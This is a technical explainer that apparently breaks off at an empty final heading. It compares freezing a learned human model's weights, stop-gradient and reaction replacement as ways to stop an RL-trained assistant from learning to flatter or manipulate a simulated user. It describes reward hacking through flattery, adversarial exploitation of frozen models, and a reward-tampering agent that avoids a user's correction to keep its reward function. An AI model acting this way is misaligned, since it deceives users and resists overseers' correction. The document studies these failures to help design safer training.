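# Freezing a Modelled Human's Weights versus Cutting the Path from an Agent's Action to Its Reward

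## The training setup: a policy, a modelled human and a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. When the agent's job is to help people, the score often depends on how a person responds. Real people are slow and expensive to consult, so developers increasingly use a learned model of a human instead. This model predicts a person's reaction to each of the agent's actions, and the prediction is used to compute the reward.

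The agent can earn more reward by doing better work, or by changing the modelled person's reaction through flattery, pressure or false reassurance. A designer who wants to remove the second route might freeze the human model's weights, block derivatives through its output, or stop the reward from depending on the reaction. These operations are easy to confuse but have very different effects.

Suppose someone gives an advice assistant a business plan and asks what to fix, and the assistant writes a page of comments. A model of the human uses the plan and the comments to predict how the person will rate the comments, say from 1 to 5. The reward is this predicted rating plus a separate score for whether the comments are correct. Training repeats this process over many thousands of plans.

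Naous, Boutilier and colleagues at Google and Georgia Tech built a similar setup in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026). They fine-tuned language models on logs of real ChatGPT conversations to simulate users. Before each simulated user message, the model writes a private evaluation of the assistant's last answer, including a 1-to-5 rating. The average rating over a conversation was the only reward for training a small assistant. On a benchmark of real user requests, the share of checklist items that the assistant satisfied rose from about 29% to 41%. The assistant became more useful, but a checklist of task requirements doesn't measure whether it also learned to please. The simulators' ratings are rough, correlating at only about 0.4 with real people's ratings of the same conversations.

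Researchers accept such a rough stand-in mostly for practical reasons. Reinforcement learning needs many trial interactions, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that each would require a user's participation. Naous and colleagues used 100,000 conversations for their training runs. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, add that conversations with real people are hard to reproduce. A half-trained assistant can also say harmful things, and Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, list avoiding exposing real people to them among the advantages of simulation. Getting the rating from the simulated user also saves computation. Naous and colleagues needed less than half the compute of an otherwise similar run that used a separate judge model.

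How well this works depends a lot on the human model. Suh and colleagues trained assistants against different simulated users, then tested them with 283 real people. Training against a language model that was only told to play a user produced no measurable improvement (a 51% win rate over the untrained assistant). Training against a simulator fine-tuned on human messages produced a 58% win rate.

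### The loop in symbols

Three equations describe one pass through the loop:

$$a = \text{policy}(s), \qquad h = H(s, a), \qquad r = R(s, a, h)$$

Here $s$ is the situation (the business plan and the request), and the policy is the network being trained, which maps a situation to an action $a$ (the comments). $H$ is the human model, $h$ is the predicted reaction, and $r$ is the reward. The chain from $a$ through $h$ to $r$ is the reaction path. The action also affects the reward directly, because $R$ takes $a$ as a separate input. In the advice case, this direct route is the check on correctness.

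The predicted reaction need not be a rating. In the experiments by Suh and colleagues, it is the simulated user's next message, and language-model judges score the whole conversation. The assistant's answer still affects the reward through the user's reaction, though less visibly, because it changes the user's next message, which is part of what the judges score.

Each of these functions has inputs and parameters. The inputs change from case to case; for $H$ they are $s$ and $a$. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the network that determine how it turns inputs into an output, and they change only when training updates them. The notation $H(s, a)$ shows only the inputs, so we write $\phi$ for the parameters of $H$ and $\theta$ for those of the policy.

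A forward pass calculates a model's output from its inputs. Here the inputs are the plan and the comments, and the output is a predicted rating. A derivative measures how much an output would change, per unit, for a small change in a number it depends on. The derivative $\partial H / \partial \phi$ is for a small change to the human model's weights, and $\partial H / \partial a$ is for a small change to the action the model is evaluating.

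### Two ways to train the policy

Backpropagated training uses derivatives of the reward, taken through the human model. The software works backward from $r$, multiplying the derivatives of each link, to find how a small change in the policy's parameters would change the reward:

$$\frac{dr}{d\theta} = \left( \frac{\partial R}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial h} \cdot \frac{\partial H}{\partial a} \right) \frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}$$

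The first term in the bracket is the direct route from action to reward, and the product after it is the reaction path. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, call this a pathwise derivative. It requires every link to respond smoothly to small changes, which suits images better than text. *SoliReward* (2025) describes the direct version, which uses a differentiable reward model's score as the loss and backpropagates its gradient into the image or video generator. This uses a lot of memory when the generator builds a picture over many steps, and *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) notes that gradients can also explode or vanish along the chain. Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two learned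 models of human preference. Their method differentiates the score only with respect to the finished picture, then trains the generator's intermediate steps toward targets shifted along that gradient. This avoids backpropagating through the generation process, but it still depends on the gradient of a modelled human's preferences.

Reward-based training uses only the reward's value. The policy samples actions, the reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of the ones that scored well. In the oldest version, REINFORCE, the update follows

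$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r \,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. The reward enters as a plain number that scales the update, and no derivative of $R$ or $H$ appears anywhere. GRPO, which both Naous and colleagues and Suh and colleagues used, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the spread, and pushes the policy toward the answers that came out above average. PPO does something similar with a learned estimate of expected reward as its yardstick. Best-of-n selection is cruder still: generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. Language assistants mostly train this way because text consists of discrete tokens, and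 a derivative cannot pass through the step that picks one. The price is noise. Schulman and colleagues observe that the variance of such estimates often grows with the number of sampled variables.

Where both families apply, they estimate the slope of the same expected reward. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) restates an older result that the two updates agree in expectation for policies that add random noise to a chosen average action, even though one of the updates never uses a slope. The two families need different information, so different interventions can affect them.

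### Manipulation as selection for influence

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions of manipulation along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it intends to, whether it does so covertly, and whether it does harm. A narrower notion, selection for influence, works better for judging a training scheme. Selection for influence is training pressure that makes an action more likely because of how that action changes the human's reaction.

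This can happen without any scheming by the assistant. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes reinforcement learning as strengthening or weakening patterns of computation in a network according to the rewards for the behaviour they produce. Suppose the assistant sometimes opens its comments with praise, for no particular reason, and the human model predicts higher ratings for those comments. Training will strengthen the habit, whether or not anything in the network represents the user's feelings.

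The definition is too broad because it covers harmless persuasion. If a clear explanation of an error leads the modelled user to understand it and give a better rating, selection for influence favours that explanation too. The definition is also too narrow, because it leaves out manipulation from other sources, such as habits that a language model picked up by imitating human text. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) looks at the finished model instead. It counts how often the model's responses contain any of eight manipulative cues, and measures whether people sign a petition or donate money after talking to it. This evidence is useful to anyone deploying an assistant, but it cannot settle whether the training scheme pushed the model toward manipulation.

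### The incentive as a path in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalises the idea and gives a test that needs only a diagram of the setup. This causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows, with no cycles. Decision nodes represent what the agent chooses, utility nodes what training maximises, and structure nodes everything else. An arrow means one quantity directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe. In the advice loop, $a$ is the decision and $r$ the utility. Arrows run from $s$ to $a$, from $s$ and $a$ to $h$, and from $s$, $a$ and $h$ to $r$.

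The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if it can change its utility by way of $X$. To make this exact, Everitt and colleagues ask what would happen if a different decision $d$ affected the world only through $X$. The incentive exists when, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid pa_D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid pa_D\,]$$

where $U$ is the utility, $pa_D$ is what the agent observes when it decides, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility when $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$ while everything else follows the original decision. In a later informal account, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest picturing two copies of the decision. Give the human model one copy of the business-plan comments and the correctness check another. If changing only the human model's copy changes the reward, there is an instrumental control incentive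 on the predicted reaction.

Under the graphical test, a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. If the path is missing, either the decision cannot change $X$ or $X$ cannot change the utility, so no choice of numbers can create the incentive. If the path is present, some choice of numbers creates the incentive, but a particular system might still lack it, for instance because its human model predicts the same rating for every answer.

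Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a recommender that earns reward for clicks. The posts it shows affect the user's opinions, and those opinions affect later clicks, so the path exists. The recommender may therefore gain by provoking strong emotions that make the user easier to predict. *MONA* (2025) uses the same test to show that its training method, unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, gives an agent no control incentive over later states and rewards.

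The method has limits, most of which its inventors acknowledge. A diagram does not show how strong an incentive is. The single-decision version does not always carry over to settings with several decisions or several agents that adapt to each other. Most important for checking a safety claim, the arrows have to be right, since a missing arrow proves nothing if the code contains the dependence.

An incentive also differs from an effect. Accurate but unwelcome comments on a business plan will change how the user feels, whatever the reward is. If the reward does not depend on those feelings, the change is a side effect and does not count as an incentive under the definition.

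Intention is a property of the agent rather than of the training scheme. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if the money were coming anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. The paper's graphical condition for intention is the same as the one for an instrumental control incentive, but a path in the graph shows only that an intention is possible. As Carroll and colleagues note, a system may never act on an incentive because it had too little data or training, or because it learned a different strategy. Ward and colleagues also describe a recommender that can keep a viewer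 watching equally well with content they like or with addictive content. Both policies are optimal, so the reward does not favour the helpful one.

### A running example

A toy version of the advice assistant keeps the arithmetic small enough to do by hand. Let the action be a single number $a$, where $a = 1$ is the best work the assistant can do and anything higher adds flattery. There is only one situation, so $s$ drops out. The human model and the reward are

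$$h = 2a, \qquad r = -(a - 1)^2 + h$$

The squared term scores the work itself. It is zero at $a = 1$ and negative on either side, so it penalises flattery as well as poor work. The modelled user's predicted reaction, however, rises by 2 for each extra unit of $a$, without limit. A forward pass at $a = 1$ gives $h = 2$ and $r = 2$. The action affects the reward both directly and through $h$, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the predicted reaction.

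A designer can intervene on this loop in three ways. Freezing the human model's weights stops training from updating the parameters of $H$, but $H$ still computes $h$ from its inputs. A stop-gradient, or detach, keeps the value of $h$ in the reward but treats it as a constant during differentiation. Reaction replacement scores the action with a baseline reaction, which $H$ predicts from a default action without using $a$, so the reward's value no longer depends on the reaction that $a$ causes.

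## What freezing the human model's weights does, and what it leaves in place

The predicted reaction depends on the human model's weights $\phi$ and on the action $a$, so the reward has a derivative with respect to each:

$$\frac{dr}{d\phi} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial H}{\partial \phi}, \qquad \frac{dr}{da} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial H}{\partial a}$$

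The derivative $dr/d\phi$ gives the direction in which to edit the human model to raise the reward. In the advice case, following it would make the model predict better ratings for the same comments. The derivative $dr/da$ gives the direction in which to change the comments themselves. Freezing the weights discards $dr/d\phi$ but leaves $dr/da$ unchanged, including the product that makes up the reaction path.

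Freezing the human model's weights fixes the rule that turns comments into predicted ratings, but different comments still get different ratings. If the model learned from its data that people rate praise highly, it will keep predicting high ratings for praise, and the policy will keep earning reward for it.

Freezing removes even less under reward-based training, because methods such as REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO never compute $dr/d\phi$ when they update the policy. The human model stays fixed by default, unless it shares weights with the policy or the developers retrain it separately. A developer who presents "we froze the simulator" as a safety feature of such a scheme is mostly describing how these methods already work.

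### The running example, trainable and frozen

To see what freezing does prevent, replace the fixed factor 2 in the toy advice assistant with a weight $w$ that starts at 2:

$$h = wa, \qquad r = -(a-1)^2 + wa$$

Suppose a careless implementation hands both $a$ and $w$ to one optimiser and asks it to raise $r$. The derivatives are

$$\frac{dr}{dw} = a, \qquad \frac{dr}{da} = -2(a-1) + w$$

At the starting point $a = 1$, $w = 2$, these equal 1 and 2. With a step size of 0.1, one update gives $a = 1.2$ and $w = 2.1$, and the next gives $a = 1.37$ and $w = 2.22$. The weight keeps growing as long as $a$ is positive, and a larger weight makes more flattery worthwhile, so neither number settles. For a given $w$, the best action is $a = 1 + w/2$. When $w$ reaches 10, the best action is $a = 6$, which gives a score of −25 for the work itself, a predicted reaction of 60 and a reward of 35. Predicted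 pleasure rises without limit, although no real person is any happier.

With $w$ frozen at 2, the derivative of the reward with respect to $a$ becomes $-2(a-1) + 2$, which is zero at $a = 2$. At that point the work scores −1 and the predicted reaction is 4, so the reward is 3. The best work, at $a = 1$, gives a reward of only 2. The direct derivative is zero there, so the entire gradient away from the best work comes through the frozen human model.

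Reward-based training reaches the same result without using any slope. If the policy samples $a = 1$, $1.5$ and $2$, the rewards are 2, 2.75 and 3, which average about 2.58. GRPO makes $a = 1$ less likely and the other two more likely, while best-of-n selection keeps only $a = 2$.

Freezing the weight here keeps the distortion finite instead of letting it grow without limit. But the size of the distortion is $w/2$, which depends on how strongly the human model already responded to flattery when training began. Freezing the weight at 6 would give $a = 4$. The result is $a = 1$ only if $w = 0$, meaning that the assistant cannot change the modelled person's reaction.

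### What freezing protects

The main benefit is that the policy's training cannot corrupt the human model. Whatever accuracy the model had before training, it keeps on the kinds of input that its developers tested. (The policy may produce other kinds of input, where nobody measured the accuracy.)

A frozen model also gives the policy a fixed target. The same comments get the same predicted rating throughout training, so developers can compare versions of the assistant. Moving targets cause trouble elsewhere in reinforcement learning. In Q-learning, a network learns to predict future reward partly from its own predictions. *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, a page in OpenAI's Spinning Up teaching materials, explains that training becomes unstable when the target depends on the same parameters being trained. The usual remedy is to compute the target with a second copy of the network that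 lags behind the first.

Safety researchers have studied a related kind of protection for the reward function itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that can alter the code or the feedback that determines their reward. One solution, which they call current-RF optimisation (RF stands for reward function), is to score imagined future states with the reward function that the agent has now. If $S_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ the reward function's parameters at that time and $k$ the moment of decision, the agent's objective changes as follows:

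$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Their example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two tiles control whether the reward function counts rocks and diamonds as +1 or −1, and the agent can flip either setting by standing on its tile. The function wrongly rewards rocks at first, and a visit to the user corrects it. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. A current-RF agent has no such reason to flip the settings, because it evaluates future outcomes with its present reward function, even if the settings later change.

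If the agent takes into account that a corrected reward function will change its later behaviour, it has a reason to preserve its current one. In the example, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. A version that ignores this effect when planning gathers diamonds as intended, without avoiding the user or touching the tiles. The proof for this version assumes that the reward function does not itself affect the state and that the reward depends only on the state.

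Even when these assumptions hold, the agent can influence what the function measures. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the reward function's input as a separate problem. In a second grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, and the reward function stays intact but rewards the fakes. They also discuss different remedies for this problem, which base rewards on the agent's whole history or on its beliefs about the underlying state.

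An agent whose reward depends on a user's satisfaction can also flatter the user without altering the reward function. Freezing a human model's weights gives the same kind of protection as current-RF optimisation and leaves the same gap.

### Standard training methods depend on the surviving path

If freezing a network's weights cut the path through it, some of the best-known methods in machine learning could not work.

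Deep deterministic policy gradient, or DDPG, trains agents whose actions are continuous numbers, such as the force on a robot's joint. It uses two networks: an actor $\mu_\theta(s)$ that picks the action, and a critic $Q(s,a)$ that estimates how much reward will follow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) gives the actor's update, which in the notation used here is

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\Big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)} \nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(s)\right]$$

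where $J$ is the expected return. This has the same form as the reaction path, with the critic in place of the human model. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes the calculation as backpropagation through the combined critic and actor networks. During this step, as OpenAI notes, the critic's parameters count as constants.

The Spinning Up code, in a function called *def ddpg()*, makes the freeze explicit. Each update goes through these steps:

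1. Take one gradient step on the critic.
2. Set `requires_grad = False` on every critic parameter, so that PyTorch skips the derivatives for those parameters.
3. Run the actor's chosen actions through the frozen critic, and use the negative of the average score as the actor's loss.
4. Backpropagate that loss through the critic to the actor, and update the actor.
5. Unfreeze the critic.

The freeze does not change what the actor learns. The actor's optimiser updates only the actor's parameters, and the code clears any leftover critic gradients before the critic's next step, so training without the freeze would produce the same actor, a little more slowly. The programmers say in a comment that they added the freeze to save computation. If it cut the path, the actor would receive no gradient in the fourth step and would learn nothing.

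Setting this flag does not guarantee constant weights, because code can still change them without gradients. The same code sets `requires_grad = False` on the lagging copies of both networks, then moves their weights 0.5% of the way toward those of the trained networks after every update.

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, depend on a frozen network in much the same way. A GAN trains an image generator $G$ against a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that an image is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compare the two to counterfeiters and police. Their algorithm updates the discriminator on real and generated images, then changes only the generator's parameters, in the direction that lowers

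$$\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)$$

where $z$ is random noise. The discriminator "is kept constant" in this step, in the words of *Physics-based Deep Learning* (2021), and its gradient steers the generator. Creswell, White and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that the generator has no direct access to real images and learns only by interacting with the discriminator. They add that developers may freeze an optimal discriminator and keep training the generator to lower its accuracy.

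The generator learns from the slope through the fixed discriminator. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the generator's crude images with high confidence, and the formula above becomes nearly flat. Goodfellow and his colleagues therefore suggest training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which gives a much stronger gradient at that stage.

They also warn against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator. The generator can collapse, turning many different noise inputs into the same image. A permanently frozen human model invites something similar. If the policy finds one reassuring phrase that raises the predicted rating of almost any business-plan review, the phrase will keep paying for the rest of training. (Retraining the human model can remove that phrase's advantage, but it brings problems of its own.)

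Adversarial examples show how much an optimiser can get out of a network whose weights never change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took trained image classifiers and altered only the images. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, weights $\theta$ and training cost $J$, they added

$$\eta = \epsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

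The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A stronger network got 89.4% wrong, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%.

Their explanation is that many small effects add up. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, shifting each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by $\epsilon m n$. With 10,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.1 and shifts of 0.01, the output rises by 10. The toy human model has a single input with a slope of 2, but a realistic one has many inputs, and the policy can gain a little from each.

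Including altered images in the training data makes the network more robust, and in one experiment it cut the error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. An optimiser can still find many of the remaining errors, and an attacker may not need the network's gradients, since different classifiers often misclassify the same altered image. A language assistant trained with GRPO cannot nudge its words the way this attack nudges pixels, but it can sample many answers and learn from those the human model overrates.

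Freezing the human model's weights leaves the policy able to use both adversarial examples and flattery. Adversarial examples exploit the model's mistakes, but flattery can work without any, because the model may correctly predict that people like it. A more accurate model would have fewer mistakes to exploit, but the flattery a policy learned from it would probably work better on real people.

### Freezing a person's state is a different operation

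Much of the confusion about freezing comes from a proposal that does cut a path from action to reward. The recommender that is rewarded for clicks can gain by changing its users' opinions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The posts may still change what the user thinks, but in the new diagram no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the reward, so the recommender no longer has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. It keeps an incentive to raise predicted clicks, which is deliberate, because this incentive makes it show posts that the user wants.

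Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call this proposal a "Frozen Preference Model". The name invites the reading that freezing a model's weights is enough, but their analysis concerns the person's state. They call a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, and suggest a person's political beliefs as an example. The frozen preference model then amounts to holding the delicate state at its present value when computing future reward:

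$$\text{do}(Z_{t+n} = z_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the current delicate state, $Z_{t+n}$ is the delicate state $n$ steps later, and "do" means setting a variable directly, regardless of what would normally cause it. Ordinary training uses the later state that results from the agent's policy $\pi$. Farquhar and colleagues write this state as a draw from $p_\pi(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$.

Training with a frozen reaction model counts as ordinary training, because in their setup the rule by which a person's opinions respond to posts stays the same throughout ordinary training too. An agent can learn to exploit this rule because it is stable. Freezing the weights of $H$ fixes how the person reacts to the agent's actions, whereas the frozen preference model fixes the opinions that go into the reward.

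The toy example makes the difference concrete. Treat $h$ as the person's mood after reading the comments. With frozen weights, $h$ is still $2a$ and the policy settles at $a = 2$. If the reward uses the person's mood from before they read anything, some constant $h_0$, it becomes

$$r = -(a-1)^2 + h_0$$

which is highest at $a = 1$, whatever $h_0$ is.

Both operations hold something constant and remove the agent's incentive to control it. The weights can be shown in the causal influence diagram as a separate node, $\phi$. If developers retrain the human model on the policy's conversations, the policy's actions affect $\phi$, and $\phi$ affects later rewards. Freezing the weights removes this route, so the agent has no control incentive on $\phi$. The route from the action through the predicted reaction to the reward remains, because the action is also a direct input to $H$.

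Farquhar and colleagues classify current-RF optimisation as a fixed-state intervention too. In that case the delicate state is the reward function, so freezing the function does protect it. "Frozen" can therefore refer to three different things:

| What stays fixed | What this removes | What the agent can still gain from | Toy example settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human model's weights | Edits to the model that raise the predicted reaction | Actions that raise the predicted reaction | $a = 2$ |
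| The person's state, such as their opinions or mood before the action | Reward for changing that state | Appealing to the state the person is already in | $a = 1$, with mood as the state |
| The reward function | The incentive to rewrite it, if the agent also ignores how a rewrite would change its later behaviour | Influencing what the function measures | $a = 2$ |

Freezing a person's state protects only what the designer counted as part of that state. Suppose the advice assistant's reward is the rating the person would have given before the conversation changed them, and the comments are still an input to the prediction. If the person already had a weakness for praise, flattery raises the reward from the first message. Similarly, a recommender rewarded for the original user's predicted clicks can still do well with clickbait if the original user would have clicked on it. Holding the whole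 reaction constant, as the toy example does with mood, prevents this, but the designer then loses whatever the reaction revealed about the quality of the work.

The frozen state also has to be the original one. Everitt and colleagues warn that the click prediction must describe the original user, excluding the effect of earlier posts on that user's opinions. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the user saw it individually. A chat assistant can easily break this condition. If the model meant to represent the original user takes the conversation so far as input, then by the third turn that input includes two of the assistant's own messages. The model then predicts the reactions of someone those messages have already influenced, even if its weights were frozen before training began.

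## What stop-gradient removes, and when it removes nothing

Backpropagation through a frozen human model still carries a gradient between the reward and the action, and training uses that gradient to update the policy. A stop-gradient removes the term of the policy's gradient that passes through the modelled human's reaction, $\frac{\partial R}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial H}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}$, and leaves only the direct term.

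The documentation for JAX, a library that differentiates programs automatically, illustrates its `stop_gradient` function by squaring 3. The result is 9 with or without `stop_gradient`, but applying it changes the derivative from 6 to 0. Applying the same function to the predicted reaction makes the gradient calculation treat $\partial H/\partial a$ as zero, which removes the second term.

In the running example, with sg for stop-gradient, this gives

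$$r = -(a-1)^2 + \text{sg}(2a), \qquad \frac{dr}{da} = -2(a-1)$$

The slope is zero at $a = 1$, so the policy settles on the best work. With frozen weights alone, it settled at $a = 2$.

The reward is still 2 at $a = 1$ and 3 at $a = 2$. If training starts from a policy that already flatters at $a = 2$, the updates lower the reward from 3 to 2 as they move the policy to the honest answer. A developer could easily mistake this drop for a bug, and keeping the highest-scoring checkpoint, which is an example of outer-loop selection, would bring the flattery back.

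### Which lines of code cut the gradient

The DDPG code freezes its critic by switching off `requires_grad`, a flag that every PyTorch array carries. According to PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017), the result of an operation requires gradients if at least one of its inputs does. A frozen human model computes the predicted reaction from its weights, which have the flag off, and the action, which has it on because it comes from a trainable policy. So the predicted reaction requires gradients, and the backward pass runs through the frozen model to the policy.

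PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* gives the same rule, but its later advice on freezing can mislead readers. It says that PyTorch won't record computations that use the frozen parameters. This is true in ordinary fine-tuning, where the frozen layers usually come first and receive only data, but PyTorch does record them when a frozen human model receives the policy's action.

The table compares the common forms. It assumes that the human model's weights are trainable unless the code freezes them.

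| Code | Slope of $h$ in the human model's weights | Slope of $h$ in the action |
|---|---|---|
| `H.requires_grad_(False)`, then `h = H(s, a)` | Removed | Kept |
| `H.eval()`, then `h = H(s, a)` | Kept | Kept |
| `h = H(s, a.detach())` | Kept | Removed |
| `h = H(s, a).detach()` | Removed | Removed |
| `with torch.no_grad(): h = H(s, a)` | Removed | Removed |
| `h = jax.lax.stop_gradient(H(s, a))` | Removed | Removed |

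In every row, the value of $h$ still changes when the action changes.

Detaching the input and detaching the output have the same effect on the policy but different effects on the human model. With a trainable weight $w$ and a detached input, the toy reaction is $h = w\,\text{sg}(a)$. The derivative of the reward with respect to $w$ is still $a$, so an optimiser that controls $w$ can inflate the predicted pleasure. Detaching the output also blocks the gradient to $w$, which prevents this.

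The stop-gradient also has to apply to everything that came from the policy, including the assistant's earlier messages in the same conversation. If the software keeps those messages in differentiable form, detaching only the newest one still lets gradients flow through the others.

There are several smaller traps:

- As PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach* explains, `detach()` returns a new array. A line that reads only `h.detach()` has no effect if the next line goes on using `h`.
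- Inside a `no_grad` block, PyTorch's *no_grad* says, results have the flag off even when their inputs have it on. If the block also contains the correctness check, the direct term disappears too, and the policy learns nothing.
- PyTorch has a faster relative of `no_grad` called inference mode. Results computed in it cannot enter later computations that PyTorch differentiates, so it suits evaluation better than a reward with a differentiable part.
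- `eval()` sounds like it should switch gradients off. It only changes how certain layers behave, such as dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

JAX has no such flag, because the programmer chooses which arguments to differentiate with respect to. Leaving $\phi$ out of that choice freezes the human model, but the slope through $a$ remains here too.

In PyTorch, `h.requires_grad` shows whether gradients can flow back through the modelled human's reaction, `h`. It is `True` when the human model's weights are frozen but the action still carries gradients, and `False` after a detach. It doesn't show whether the reward's value depends on the reaction, which can be tested by changing the action and computing the reward again.

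### A detached reaction can still move the policy

In the running example the reaction is simply added to the score for the work, so once its slope is gone it has no influence on the update. Many realistic rewards are less tidy. Suppose the reward measures how much advice the person takes up, and a pleased person takes up more of whatever the assistant offers. The action and the reaction then multiply:

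$$r = -(a-1)^2 + 0.25\,a\,h, \qquad h = 2a$$

With full gradients, substituting $h = 2a$ gives $r = -(a-1)^2 + 0.5a^2$. Its slope is $2 - a$, so the policy settles at $a = 2$.

With a stop-gradient, the software differentiates as if $h$ were constant and gets $-2(a-1) + 0.25h$. The forward pass still supplies the current value of $h$, which is $2a$, so the update is $2 - 1.5a$. The policy settles at $a = 4/3$.

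If the reward uses the reaction to the default action $a = 0$, then $h = 0$ and the policy settles at $a = 1$.

So the stop-gradient removes only part of the distortion. The update no longer credits an action for making the person more pleased, but it still credits raising $a$ while the person is pleased, and they are pleased because of $a$. This feedback is easy to follow if the policy finds its best action for a fixed reaction $h$, which is $1 + h/8$, before the human model makes a new prediction. Starting from $a = 1$, the reaction is 2 and the next action is 1.25. That raises the reaction to 2.5 and the action to 1.3125. The next action is about 1.328, and the actions continue to rise toward 4/3.

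To describe this in general, write the reward as a function of two copies of the policy, $u(x, y)$. The first copy affects the reward directly and the second affects it through the reaction. Here

$$u(x, y) = -(x-1)^2 + 0.5\,xy$$

Ordinary training maximises $u(\pi, \pi)$, moving both copies together. Stop-gradient training follows the slope of $u(\pi, \text{sg}(\pi))$, which moves the first copy and then updates the second to match. When $u$ has a single peak in its first argument, this process can only come to rest at a policy that satisfies

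$$\pi = \arg\max_p \, u(p, \pi)$$

This is an equilibrium because no other action scores higher given the reaction that the policy produces. Another action may still score higher once the reaction changes with it. In the example, the reward is about 0.78 at $a = 4/3$ and 1 at $a = 2$.

If we replace 0.25 with a general strength $k$, training with full gradients settles at $a = 1/(1-2k)$ when $k$ is below one half, and training with a stop-gradient settles at $a = 1/(1-k)$. For small $k$ these are roughly $1 + 2k$ and $1 + k$, so the stop-gradient removes only about half of the distortion. It helps more when the interaction is strong. At $k = 0.6$, the full reward rises without limit as $a$ grows, but stop-gradient training settles at $a = 2.5$.

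Equilibria can also be harder to reach than optima. At $k = -1$, a policy that fully re-optimises against each new reaction alternates forever between $a = 1$ and $a = 0$, although small gradient steps settle at 0.5. In general, a stop-gradient update need not increase any objective. JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* illustrates this with TD(0), a standard method in which a network learns to predict future reward partly from its own next prediction. The usual update holds that next prediction constant and, according to the page, is not the gradient of any loss function. In the page's worked example, the update to three parameters is $(1.2, 2.4, -1.2)$ with the stop-gradient and $(-1.2, 1.2, -1.2)$ without it, so the first parameter moves in opposite directions in the two cases.

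There may also be several equilibria. If the strength stays at 0.25 but the modelled person is wary ($h = 0$) until $a$ reaches 1.2 and delighted ($h = 8$) from then on, the best action for a fixed reaction is 1 for the wary person and 2 for the delighted one. Both are equilibria, because each action produces the reaction it is best for. A policy that starts out honest stays honest, while one that starts at $a = 1.3$ climbs to 2 under the same training code. The stop-gradient makes no difference, because the reaction is flat on both sides of the jump and so has no gradient to remove.

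A learned human model would probably smooth that jump into a ramp that full gradients can climb. *PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, 2024) shows how much smoothing can matter, using a ball thrown toward a wall that it sticks to. The distance the ball travels jumps as the throwing angle changes. Gradient descent stopped 16.85 short of the best result on the true function, but only 3.47 short on a heavily smoothed neural network that described the physics less accurately. A smoothed human model could likewise lead a policy to a reaction that it would never find by following the exact gradient. A stop-gradient prevents the policy from finding the reaction this way.

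### Performative stability and optimality

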